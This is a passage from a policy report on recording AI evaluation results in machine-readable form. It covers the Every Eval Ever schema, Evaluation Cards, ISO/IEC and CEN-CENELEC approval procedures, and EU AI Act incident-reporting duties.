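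The metric field also has to be precise. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals *e*^(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the model's total error on the text and *N* is the text's length. Some programs count length in words and others in tokens, the pieces into which a model splits its text. On the same text, with the same total error, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Another model, OPT-6.7B, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. Llama leads by 5.4 points if both scores are per token, but by only 2.1 if a reader compares its word score with OPT's token score. The labels "perplexity" and "lower is better" would be correct in both cases, so they would not reveal the mismatch.

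Hardly anyone would enter all this by hand, so the coalition supplies converters for HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. A validator then checks each submission against the schema. Every Eval Ever is ahead of ETSI's incident format in this respect, because a validator can't load the code ETSI published.

The converters can also introduce errors. If an individual answer in an lm-eval-harness log has no numeric score, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer as incorrect. If a HELM log doesn't include the time of the evaluation, the converter enters the time of conversion instead. The project's rule for missing settings is to record that they are missing, and applying that rule to scores and times would prevent both errors.

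### What the repository contains

By 4 May 2026 the coalition had collected more than 200,000 results from 31 reporting formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the total at about 230,000. The cost of repeating the tests is a good reason to keep even incomplete records. It would be an estimated $221,000 at mid-range prices if each benchmark had 1,000 short questions, and Batzner and colleagues think the true figure would be far higher.

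The collection is less varied than those totals suggest. About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and another 12% come from Hugging Face. The number of models is also too high, because it counts different spellings of the same name separately. The list of the 25 most tested models includes "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604, so a search for one spelling would miss about half the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears twice. Leaving aside the human baseline, five companies account for 23 of the 24 most tested systems.

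The researchers' main finding is that testers report little besides the score. Over 98% of the runs don't identify the hosted service that ran the model. The field is absent in 81% and contains "unknown" in 18%, so analysts have to check for both. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, a few very large sources no longer dominate, and the average is 27% for the hosted service and 23% for temperature. IBM Research's article, written by people close to the project, presents 2% for the hosted service and "less than 25%" for temperature as if they were comparable, although the first is a share of results and the second is an average across formats.

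### What the schema can't yet express

The EvalEval Coalition's July 2026 *Review summary* for version 0.2.2 counts 79 open comments and no resolved ones. Many are replies in the same discussion, so the count doesn't mean there are 79 separate defects.

One reviewer asked how to record systems that combine several models, such as those with a router that sends each question to whichever model suits it. The reply was that the schema would support them once it became more modular. Until then, the model field has room for only one model. Suppose a bank tests a customer-service system in which a small model answers easy questions and a large one answers the rest. If the bank names the large model, anyone who looks up that model will find a score that partly reflects the small model's answers. If the bank invents a name for the combination, nobody who searches for either model will find the result.

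A simpler problem is that the schema has no field to distinguish combined scores from individual ones. Global MMLU Lite, a multilingual benchmark, has a score for each language and another for all of them together, so a program that averages every score in the file would count each language twice. One reviewer's software already relies on guesswork to identify the combined scores.

The identifier is also unreliable for recognising duplicates. It combines the benchmark, the model and the record's creation time, so the same result submitted by two people gets two identifiers. Batzner and colleagues accept this deliberately because they would rather keep duplicates than delete a genuine repeat of a test. The validator warns about likely duplicates, but analysts still have to deal with them, as they do when two reports of one warehouse accident reach different databases.

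Other comments concern words that the schema defines too loosely. Contributors who tested a model with their own code have entered many different things as the name of the software. Reviewers discussed whether these contributors should enter "custom" or "unknown". The schema needs "custom" for software that the tester wrote and "unknown" for cases where the contributor doesn't know what the tester used.

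It is also unclear how to record the evaluator's relationship to the developer. Batzner and colleagues list these values: the developer, an independent party and the contributor of the record. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same schema but lists first-party, third-party and "collaborative". It is hard to know what to enter when a website republishes a developer's own score. A proposed correction for one such site, LLM Stats, would classify the result by who produced the score and record the site separately as the aggregator. Otherwise a developer's own claim could look like independent confirmation.

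Batzner and colleagues add that the schema only partly supports tests with images or sound, tests based on human preferences, and tests of several agents at once. Even so, a proposal at Drupal, an open-source web publishing project, would use the schema for Drupal's own test results.

### What Evaluation Cards add

A complete record can still be hard to interpret. Evaluation Cards, another EvalEval project, combine results from Every Eval Ever with benchmark descriptions and model details. Reuel and colleagues based the design on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who run evaluations, build AI systems or work on policy.

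The cards place each score in a hierarchy of up to five levels. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" could refer to several tests. The card specifies the MATH family, the collection published by the company Artificial Analysis, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced section, and accuracy as the metric. The website also has two views of the same data. Researchers see a list of missing settings, while other readers see a plain sentence saying that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model.

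Each card has four signals, which Reuel and colleagues also computed for their whole collection of about 102,000 results.

| Signal | What it checks | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | whether the record has the basic settings for a repeat run | 96.5% lack at least one | omits hardware and random seeds |
| Completeness | how many of 28 descriptive fields have an entry | median of 10.7% per benchmark | doesn't judge the quality of the entries |
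| Provenance | who reported the result | 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs have only one reporting party | relies on what contributors enter |
| Comparability | whether setups and scores differ | 94 of 181 groups with several organisations differ by more than 5% | ignores random variation |

The reproducibility result is striking because most records need only a temperature and a maximum reply length to pass the test. Evaluations of agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code, also need the name of the harness, a plan and limits on the run. None of the agent records included a plan or limits. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside tester had reported a result, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' records contained 16.6% on average. Part of this gap may be due to how the results were collected. A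 converter can copy the temperature from an outside tester's log, but a developer may publish only a table of scores and mention the temperature elsewhere or not at all.

The 10.7% median, or three of the 28 fields, needs more caution because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching benchmark description for the cards to draw on. For the other 424, many fields were bound to be empty even if the benchmark's own paper covered them well. The median therefore partly reflects how much existing documentation the project had processed. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting itself and expect them on any platform with the same sources. That seems right for settings nobody published, but less so for these benchmark fields.

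Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and 7.2% of those differed by more than the threshold, so the comparability result doesn't mean that half of all published scores are in dispute. The much higher rate in the table applies to the 181 groups of results from several organisations. Some differences above 5% may also be due to chance. For example, chance could explain the difference between the 74% and 80% that Epoch obtained for gpt-oss, which would exceed the threshold. The signal could allow for chance if more records included the number of questions.

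The list of settings developers are asked to report is still changing. One page of the project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards*, lists temperature, maximum length, the harness and, for agents, the plan and limits. Another, *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, lists decoding settings, reasoning budget, output length, the harness and its version, context handling, the test set and the number of attempts. The longer list is better because the Astra runs differed in reasoning effort and context handling. But developers who had followed the shorter one would have to add settings to their existing reports, and the 96.5% figure would probably change if the signal used the longer list.

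### Formats for benchmarks, datasets and logs

A result record usually contains only the benchmark's name and a link to its data. BenchmarkCards is a format from IBM and the University of Notre Dame for describing what a benchmark is supposed to measure, where its questions came from, how to score the answers and what its limits are. For the chatbot test in the first section, a card would explain what counts as an abusive reply, while the Every Eval Ever record would contain Heron-2's score of 0.31. One card can serve every model that takes the test, so the records don't need to repeat the description.

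Because authors rarely fill in such forms, Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to draft them from papers and online repositories, then checks the drafts for factual consistency. Evaluation Cards obtained the 211 descriptions this way. The method saves a lot of writing, but the drafts can't supply facts that a benchmark's creators never published.

MLCommons' Croissant format does the same job for datasets. It describes the files, the structure of the records and the licence in a form that software can read. Batzner and colleagues modelled their design process on Croissant's. MLCommons also has a format for its MLPerf speed tests. Companies submit a structured description of their hardware and software along with the logs, and a program checks the submission. MLPerf shows that competing companies will fill in detailed records when they can't enter the comparison without them. But its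 fields are better suited to describing a computer's speed than the content of an answer, so they wouldn't be much use for recording Heron-2's abusive replies.

The Inspect log is the most detailed of these formats. Batzner and colleagues describe a log as containing the task, dataset, model, software versions and settings, the steps the system followed, the times, the overall scores and a trace of each answer. If another AI model marked the answers, the log can include that model's name and instructions. These details matter for a test like Heron-2's, where a stricter marker would find more abuse in the same 500 replies. The log also covers the tools an agent could use and the sandbox (isolated environment) it ran in.

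All this takes testers almost no extra work, because Inspect writes the log as it runs the test. But the format describes Inspect's own runs, and most results in the repository came from papers and leaderboards. The two formats therefore work best together. Testers can keep the full log for anyone who wants to investigate a result, and use the converter to produce a shorter record to compare with results from other software.

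### What the formal standards cover

SC 42 and its sister committee for software engineering have published several documents relevant to AI testing. The main ones are ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) on AI terminology, ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) on classification performance, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) on testing AI systems, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 (2021) on test documentation for software of any kind. In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models.

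| Document | What it fixes | Use for the Heron-2 test |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | vocabulary | the meaning of terms such as "model" and "AI system" |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | method | measuring how often a program that sorts replies into "abusive" and "acceptable" is right |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | method | planning the test and choosing test techniques |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 | templates for documents | the headings of a written test report |
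| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | method | choosing the benchmark, running it and reporting the result |

None of these provides a machine-readable record of an AI evaluation. The templates in 29119-3 come closest, but they are for documents that people read. Two laboratories could follow them and still write "temperature 0.7" in different places, and a program comparing the reports wouldn't find both.

TS 4213 also shows how quickly a method can become too narrow. It covers classification, where a system chooses from a fixed set of categories and each choice is right or wrong. This works for a spam filter but is much less help with a chatbot's free-text replies or an agent that spends an hour repairing a program. A later draft from SC 42 extends the method to regression, clustering and recommendation, but not to free-text replies or agent tasks.

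NIST's guide is closer to current practice, and government AI institutes in several countries have run joint tests to compare their methods. This work helps testers get results worth comparing, but it doesn't give them a common file format for publishing those results. A guide can recommend that testers report a setting without specifying the field's name or permitted values. The European Commission hasn't yet issued a standardisation request for general-purpose models, so no harmonised standard is being developed to define a common format.

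### Fixing the record while the tests change

The usual argument against a formal standard is that evaluation changes too fast. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that most testing still relies on static benchmarks, aggregate scores and one-off criteria for success, although AI systems now combine several components and use tools. If a committee had spent the past three years agreeing on how to run a multiple-choice benchmark, even a good standard would now cover a kind of test that interests fewer people.

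But this is mainly an argument against standardising the tests. The record format can stay the same when the tests change, just as a laboratory form can have boxes for the test, the result and the units without listing every test doctors might order. Every Eval Ever offers some evidence for this, since its repository holds results from multiple-choice exams, coding tasks and tool-using agents under the same top-level fields. When the coalition adds a field, older records remain valid under the version their contributors used.

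The reply works less well for agents, because what a tester needs to record about them has changed too. Five years ago, a committee could reasonably have decided that the model's name was enough, but an agent also has a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and decides what happens after each step. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with another called CORE-Agent. The slightly older Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1% against 42.2% with Claude Code. Since the better scaffold depends on the model, one can't simply adjust scores for a good or bad scaffold. A schema that identified only the model would leave the gap of more than 35 points between Opus 4.5's two scores unexplained.

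The fields therefore differ in how soon a formal body could fix them. The core could contain what any evaluation needs, whether of a chatbot or an agent: an identifier, a date, the name and version of the system, the tester's identity, the name and version of the benchmark and software, the metric with its unit and direction, the number of tasks and some measure of uncertainty. The system field should allow several components from the start, since reviewers have already asked for that change. Temperature, reasoning budget, scaffold, tools and limits on the run belong in extensions that a coalition can revise every few months. These fields are just as important as the core. The Astra scores differed because of something in this group, so a core record alone would be enough to find a result but often not to compare it with others.

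If a formal committee adopted version 0.2.2 now, it would also adopt the unclear evaluator relationship and the identifiers that change when someone resubmits a result. These faults are easier to fix before regulators and suppliers build software around them. Waiting also causes a problem, because a law can't sensibly require developers to supply "the basic settings" while one coalition publishes two lists of them. The coalition could shorten the wait by settling the comments on the core fields first and then leaving those fields unchanged for a year. If contributors can record new kinds of test during that year without changing the core, a committee will have much better evidence that the core is ready to standardise.

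## Taking a schema through each body: stages, votes and time

ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC approve a schema through a series of votes among national bodies. An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification by itself, and a research coalition can release a new version whenever its maintainers agree. The formal routes are reputed to take three years or more, and most of that time seems to be spent writing the draft. Approval of the finished text took nine months in one recent European case and 14 months in an older ISO/IEC one.

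### ISO/IEC

An ISO/IEC project starts with a proposal, on which the committee's participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which apply to all ISO/IEC technical work, require approval from two-thirds of those voting. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the supporters also have to send experts, which stops countries from voting for work that nobody will do. A "no" without a stated reason doesn't count. The text then goes through four drafts.

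| Draft | What happens | Who decides | Time for comments or votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working draft | experts write the text | the experts, by consensus | no fixed period |
| Committee draft | national bodies comment | the chair, who judges whether there is consensus | 8 weeks, or up to 16 |
| Enquiry draft | national bodies vote and comment | two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
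| Final draft | national bodies vote on a text that can no longer change | the same thresholds | 6 weeks |

Consensus means that no important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. The committee's leaders decide whether this is so. They have to try to resolve such opposition, but nobody has a veto.

The limit on negative votes means a draft needs 75% support if only participating members vote. With 70% support, it would pass the two-thirds test but exceed the 25% limit, because 30% are against. Favorable votes from countries that observe the committee can make up the difference.

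The default periods for the proposal, the committee draft and the two later votes add up to 38 weeks. *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023) puts the whole route at 24 to 36 months, depending on complexity. The rest goes on drafting, arguing about comments, editing and translation. ISO/IEC automatically cancels a project that hasn't reached the final draft within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months.

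Garris gives 6 July 2025 as the start of ISO/IEC 25870, the incident standard, and 19 October 2027 as the target, a little over 27 months later. That is fairly ambitious for this route. In June 2026, after 11 months, the project was still at the working draft stage. Once the enquiry vote opens, the rules allow up to 52 weeks before publication: 12 for the vote, 16 to prepare the final text, 12 to send it out, six for the final vote and six to publish. If every step took its full time, the vote would have to open by October 2026 to meet the target, and the project would normally have to go through the committee draft stage first.

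The committee can make up time by working faster than the rules require. It can also omit the committee draft, or skip the final vote if it makes no technical changes after the enquiry. Neither is a good idea while the committee is still deciding which fields to include, since the committee draft is national bodies' main chance to comment on them.

### CEN-CENELEC

A European project needs at least five national members willing to take part. Once CEN-CENELEC accepts it, a "standstill" normally prevents all members from publishing a national standard on the same subject. If CEN-CENELEC took on an incident schema, the German body would have to drop any plan for a different national one.

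Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the committee's draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body while the national bodies vote. This takes 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for an extension beforehand. The committee considers the comments and revises the text, and the national bodies then hold a second, formal vote, which lasts eight weeks. According to CENELEC's *Formal Vote*, two weeks of editing and five of translation come before that vote.

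CEN and CENELEC count the votes differently. A draft passes in CEN if 55% of the votes are in favour and the countries that voted for it have 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes. Under either rule, a few large countries can block a text that most members support.

If the Commission requested the standard, every vote has two counts, one of all members and one of only the "Blue-type" members, essentially the national bodies of the EU and the European Economic Area. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, a draft passes if the Blue-type members approve it, however the others vote. If the Blue-type members reject a draft that passes the full count, the technical boards discuss it, and the Blue-type members decide if the boards can't agree. CEN introduced the double count to comply with a 2022 EU regulation. Members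 outside the group can still influence a harmonised standard through drafting and comments, but their votes can't decide whether it passes.

After the vote, the European Commission still has to assess a harmonised standard before citing it in the Official Journal.

CEN-CENELEC also has simpler options. Its own technical specifications need only one 12-week vote, with the same thresholds, and usually impose no standstill. They are meant partly for subjects that are still developing, so they would suit an evaluation schema. A workshop agreement is simpler still, because it records only what a named group of people and organisations agreed. It can take the form of computer code, so a workshop could publish the schema file itself.

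### ETSI and open coalitions

ETSI's technical specifications are quicker because its committees don't have to wait for national bodies to consult people in their own countries. ETSI also publishes full European Standards, which national standards bodies put to a public enquiry and a vote. ETSI chose a technical specification for its incident format, so there was no public enquiry in which somebody outside the committee might have tried to load the code and reported the missing commas before publication.

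Every Eval Ever has no formal vote, so its core maintainers can publish a new version as soon as they have dealt with the comments on the last one. But they have no deadline for doing so, whereas an ISO/IEC committee must respond to every comment and loses its project if it takes too long. The backlog of comments on version 0.2.2 shows why such rules can be useful.

### Putting an outside specification straight to the vote

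A coalition that wants a formal standard can ask the national bodies to accept its finished specification as it stands, without having a committee rewrite the schema. JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee above SC 42, offered this through the "PAS Transposition Process" in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023). The 2026 Directives replace it with a similar procedure for "Recognized Submitters".

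The organisation first applies to the relevant committee for recognition. Participating members vote on the application for eight weeks, and two-thirds of those voting must approve it. Recognition lasts two years at first, and the organisation must submit a document within six months or ask for a six-month extension. The committee then holds a four-week vote on whether to start the adoption, which also needs two-thirds approval. If the vote passes, the document goes directly to the ordinary 12-week enquiry. The votes take 24 weeks in total for a newcomer and 16 for an organisation that is already recognised.

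The national bodies can't negotiate much over the text. If their comments show that it needs immediate technical changes, the adoption stops, unless the organisation agreed in advance to let the document go through the regular stages. The route therefore best suits a specification that people have used for years. EvalEval could apply, but a reviewer from any national body could stop the adoption by pointing to the unreliable identifiers in version 0.2.2.

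SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, took the older version of this route. Large companies had already backed the format for more than a decade, according to the Linux Foundation's *SPDX Becomes Internationally Recognized Standard for Software Bill of Materials* (2021). The Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that prepares such submissions, gained recognition in May 2020. It submitted SPDX the following month, according to TFiR's *SPDX 2.2 Is The Second ISO/IEC JTC 1 Submission From JDF*.

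The vote ran from 8 December 2020 to 2 March 2021, according to the cover of the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information Technology -- SPDX® Specification V2.2.1* (2020). ISO/IEC (2021) published the standard on 24 August 2021. The whole process took about 14 months, including the 12-week vote. Newberry's diagram of the route, which he drew for organisations considering it, shows eight weeks of processing and translation followed by a three-month ballot. SPDX took nearly three times as long as those two steps together, so a coalition that relied on the diagram would probably wait longer than it had planned.

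An easily confused alternative is the Publicly Available Specification, which is also a type of ISO/IEC document but has a lower standing than an International Standard. A committee can publish one by adopting an outside organisation's existing document. The chair can start the ballot, which lasts eight weeks and needs only a simple majority of the participating members voting. The document expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type, and ISO/IEC allows competing specifications on the same subject. This looks like a better fit for a young evaluation schema than a full standard, because national bodies would give the schema some formal recognition without committing to it permanently.

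### One text for ISO/IEC and Europe

Before CEN-CENELEC writes a standard, it has to check whether an international text would be acceptable or whether ISO or IEC could do the work. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC, let an international committee write the text, which European and international members then vote on in parallel.

The AI logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, follows this pattern under ISO's lead. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that ISO registered the enquiry draft on 17 September 2025 and planned to open a three-month ballot on 18 November, after translation. This schedule suggests that a project can spend about two months without anyone changing or voting on the text.

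Parallel voting avoids two incompatible drafts, but it ties Europe to the international timetable. Later reviews also follow ISO/IEC's schedule, since CEN-CENELEC doesn't run its own review of standards adopted this way. An international text may not cover what European law requires. The Commission can cite the text only if it has an annex that matches its clauses to the legislation.

In the same newsletter, the logging standard has a cross-reference to the European committee, but ISO/IEC 25870, the incident standard, does not. If the incident standard isn't a parallel project, Europe can still adopt it after publication, but that will take a separate European vote. National bodies could adopt the ISO/IEC text unchanged in the meantime.

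### How long real projects took

The table compares the projects most relevant to AI schemas, with SPDX as the example of an outside specification.

| Document | Starting point | End point | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25870, incident fields | registration, July 2025 | planned publication, October 2027 | 27 months, if on time |
| ETSI incident format | OECD's publication of its list, February 2025 | ETSI's publication, March 2026 | 13 months |
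| EN 18286, quality management for AI | Commission's request, May 2023 | citation in the Official Journal, October 2026 | 41 months |
| SPDX | submission to JTC 1, June 2020 | publication by ISO/IEC, August 2021 | 14 months |
| Every Eval Ever | launch, February 2026 | paper documenting version 0.2.2, June 2026 | 4 months |

These figures can't be used to rank the bodies, because the periods they cover start and end at different points. The 27 months for ISO/IEC are planned, and the committee had the OECD's 29 fields to start from. ETSI's 13 months are counted from another organisation's publication rather than from the opening of its own work item, so they don't measure how long ETSI spent on the format. An ETSI presentation from the Polish presidency of the EU Council, which ended in June 2025, already contained a plan for the format, so at least eight months passed between plan and publication.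 The SPDX figure excludes the decade of work before submission, and Every Eval Ever was already public at the start of the period counted for it.

EN 18286 is the least comparable. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for AI governance, so its drafters had to agree on what companies should do as well as what a form should contain. They also started before the law was final, as the Commission made its request in May 2023 and the EU published the AI Act in July 2024. The standard took 27 months from the Act's publication, the same as the plan for ISO/IEC 25870.

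Drafting took about 29 of the 41 months, from the request to the working group's unanimous agreement on a draft on 14 October 2025. The public enquiry and the steps around it took about three more, ending on 22 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the standard was adopted on 12 July and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The rest of the approval therefore took nearly six months, and the Commission's assessment and citation about three.

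The estimate of nine to 14 months for a finished text comes from two cases. EN 18286 went from an agreed draft to adoption in nine months, and SPDX went from submission to publication in 14. That is a small sample, but it suggests that a coalition or the OECD can save a formal body far more time by supplying a good draft than the body can save by shortening its votes.

CEN-CENELEC's committee, JTC 21, missed the original deadline of April 2025 for the whole set of AI Act standards. The Commission updated its request in June 2025, but official documents disagree on the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing on the law's timetable, gives August 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for a working party, gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible, because two months would have been too short for drafts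 that weren't yet ready for public enquiry. August 2025 may be left over from an earlier schedule. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reports that the standards were due that month but would slip to 2026. If the deadline was August 2026, EN 18286 met it, but the other standards did not and were still in development in October 2026.

The Council slides attribute the delay to the complexity of the subject, the need for consensus and the number of experts who had never written a standard before. The newsletter adamleonsmith adds that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. It also lists late standards in other fields, including a revision of the European cement standard that had been under way for more than a decade, so AI alone does not explain the delays. A schema for incident reports might avoid some of these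 problems because people already collect such reports.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament's briefing gives the missing standards as one reason.

### The dispute over skipping the formal vote

On 30 September 2025, with the high-risk rules still due to apply the following August, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new JTC 21 projects unless the Commission had requested them. The freeze was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments. The Commission hasn't requested an evaluation schema, so anyone who proposed a European one would have had to wait.

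The boards made the more controversial decisions on 14–16 October. They allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. They also asked the committee to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments.

Several committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Critics argued that fewer steps and a smaller circle of authors weakened the principle on which European standards rest. The problem was worse because the accelerated drafts covered the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, datasets and bias, on which agreement had been particularly difficult.

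CEN and CENELEC defended the package in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They called it exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organisations that represent groups such as consumers and small businesses. The working groups would still see each draft, and the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. If the committee skipped the formal vote, it would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, starting work on that version immediately after publication. ETUC reports that the JTC 21 chair also drew up an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns.

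The reply is fairly convincing on the right to vote. The same national bodies vote in the enquiry, with the same thresholds, so no country loses its say. CEN-CENELEC's regular rules already let a committee skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry if it has accepted no technical changes. The time saved is considerable, since in CENELEC the vote and the editing and translation before it take about 15 weeks.

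It is much less convincing on the comments. Suppose an incident schema goes to enquiry with a severity scale that lacks "disaster", and a national body points this out. Adding the value is a technical change, so the formal vote goes ahead. To skip that vote and save the 15 weeks, the committee has to publish a scale it knows is incomplete. The promised next version then needs another 12-week enquiry, and suppliers may have to change their software twice. The shortcut works well for a text that needs no correction, but it gives a committee under pressure a reason to reject good corrections.

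The small drafting group is harder to judge. Somebody had to finish six badly delayed drafts, and a few people can usually edit a text faster than a large committee. But if the drafts were late because the members disagreed about bias or datasets, a smaller group could only have chosen a side, and the other experts would then have seen that choice in a nearly finished text.

EN 18286 is weak evidence of whether the measures worked. Its working group had already agreed on the draft on 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began. Nearly six months passed between the end of its enquiry and its adoption, long enough for a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC wanted the whole set available by the last quarter of 2026, and by October the Commission had cited one standard.

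### Correcting an error or adding a field

Suppose a published schema is missing a comma, and its users also want a new field for a shared incident number. Adding the comma only makes the schema work as intended, while adding the field changes what every record contains.

| Route | Missing comma | New field |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | correction, with no ballot and no fixed deadline | amendment, with a 12-week vote and usually a six-week one |
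| ISO/IEC standard adopted from outside, if the submitter maintains it | correction, as above | repeat of the adoption, with a four-week and a 12-week vote |
| CEN-CENELEC standard | corrigendum, with no vote | amendment, with a 12-week enquiry and usually an eight-week vote |
| CEN-CENELEC technical specification | corrigendum, with no vote | new edition, with a 12-week vote |
| ETSI technical specification | new version from the committee | new version from the committee |
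| Community specification | new release from the maintainers | new release from the maintainers |

The formal bodies restrict corrections to mistakes that could lead people to apply a document incorrectly or unsafely. CEN-CENELEC gives minor printing errors as an example of what doesn't qualify. A wrong comma would be a minor error in ordinary prose, but in code it can stop a validator from loading the schema, so the committee would have a strong case for correcting it. An out-of-date list of values wouldn't qualify for correction under either body's rules.

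Adding a field to a schema takes longer than the voting periods alone, because an amendment also goes through drafting and comments, like the original standard. Even a simple amendment would probably take most of a year. ISO/IEC allows two separate amendments to a standard, and CEN-CENELEC allows three, before the committee has to publish a new edition. If a CEN-CENELEC member faces an urgent safety or health problem during the standstill, the whole amendment procedure has to finish within four months.

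ISO/IEC can also answer questions about a published text. A working group that accepts a request for clarification has four weeks to respond. It could say whether a near miss belongs under "hazard", for example, but it couldn't add a severity level, because a clarification can't change the standard's provisions.

When a standards body adopts an outside specification, its official text can fall far behind the version people use. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue showed that a second edition of SPDX, covering AI models and datasets as well as software, had completed its vote but was still unpublished, almost five years after the first edition. A regulator that referred to the ISO/IEC standard during that time would have pointed companies to a text that didn't cover AI models and datasets.

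ETSI and the open coalitions have the simplest procedures, but quick repairs also require staff to notice errors, rewrite the code and test it. ETSI could approve a corrected incident format without consulting any national body, yet the faulty version apparently hasn't been replaced.

ISO/IEC has a better way to update the parts of a schema that change often. A committee can ask for a maintenance agency, a small body authorised to update specified parts of a standard under its own approved rules, or it can publish the standard as a database with a separate procedure for changes. The incident standard could keep its fields in the main text and leave the lists of harm types and AI tasks to a maintenance agency. A shared incident number might also need a registration authority, which issues unique identifiers and keeps a register of them. ISO/IEC wants committees to request either body early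 enough for a decision before publication, so the group working on 25870 would have to raise the matter while it is still drafting.

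## Making one incident report serve several jurisdictions

A company can owe several authorities a report about the same AI incident, and each authority may have its own deadline and definition of a reportable event. With a shared schema, the company can avoid describing the event from scratch each time, but it still has to check each authority's rules to determine whether a report is due.

### What the laws require

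The EU's AI Act sets two main reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or built into medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose developers can sign a voluntary code of practice. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for these models. A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers security problems in digital products.

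ETSI reprints Article 73, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty in Article 55. The Council of the EU (2026) published the amendments that lawmakers adopted in July. For the Cyber Resilience Act, the table follows The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

| Duty | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Applies from |
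|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | authorities of the member states where it happened | draft template with five sections | probably December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 75(1a): high-risk systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model | serious incident | as for Article 73 | AI Office | as for Article 73 | as for Article 73 |
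| AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 of the code: general-purpose models with systemic risk | serious incident | "without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | relevant information and possible corrective measures, on a separate template | enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: digital products | actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a full notification, then a final report | a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | three successive reports | 11 September 2026 |

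Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadlines in Article 73 run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the warehouse collapse happens in 2028, with high-risk rota software launched that January, and the supplier hears of it on 1 March. The supplier has until 16 March to report if the employee's injuries count as serious harm, or until 11 March if she dies. It has to report sooner if it establishes before then that a causal link is reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It also has to investigate, and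 it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might hide the cause.

It is unclear when Article 73 starts to apply. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the high-risk requirements that lawmakers planned to postpone, but the adopted text postpones three sections of the Act and doesn't mention Article 73. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when provisions not yet in application generally took effect. Read literally, this means Article 73 already applies. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so it seems to bind no one before December 2027. Even after that, a system already on the market stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly, with a separate deadline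 of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. If the supplier had launched the rota software in 2026 and hardly changed it, the 2028 collapse might never lead to an official report.

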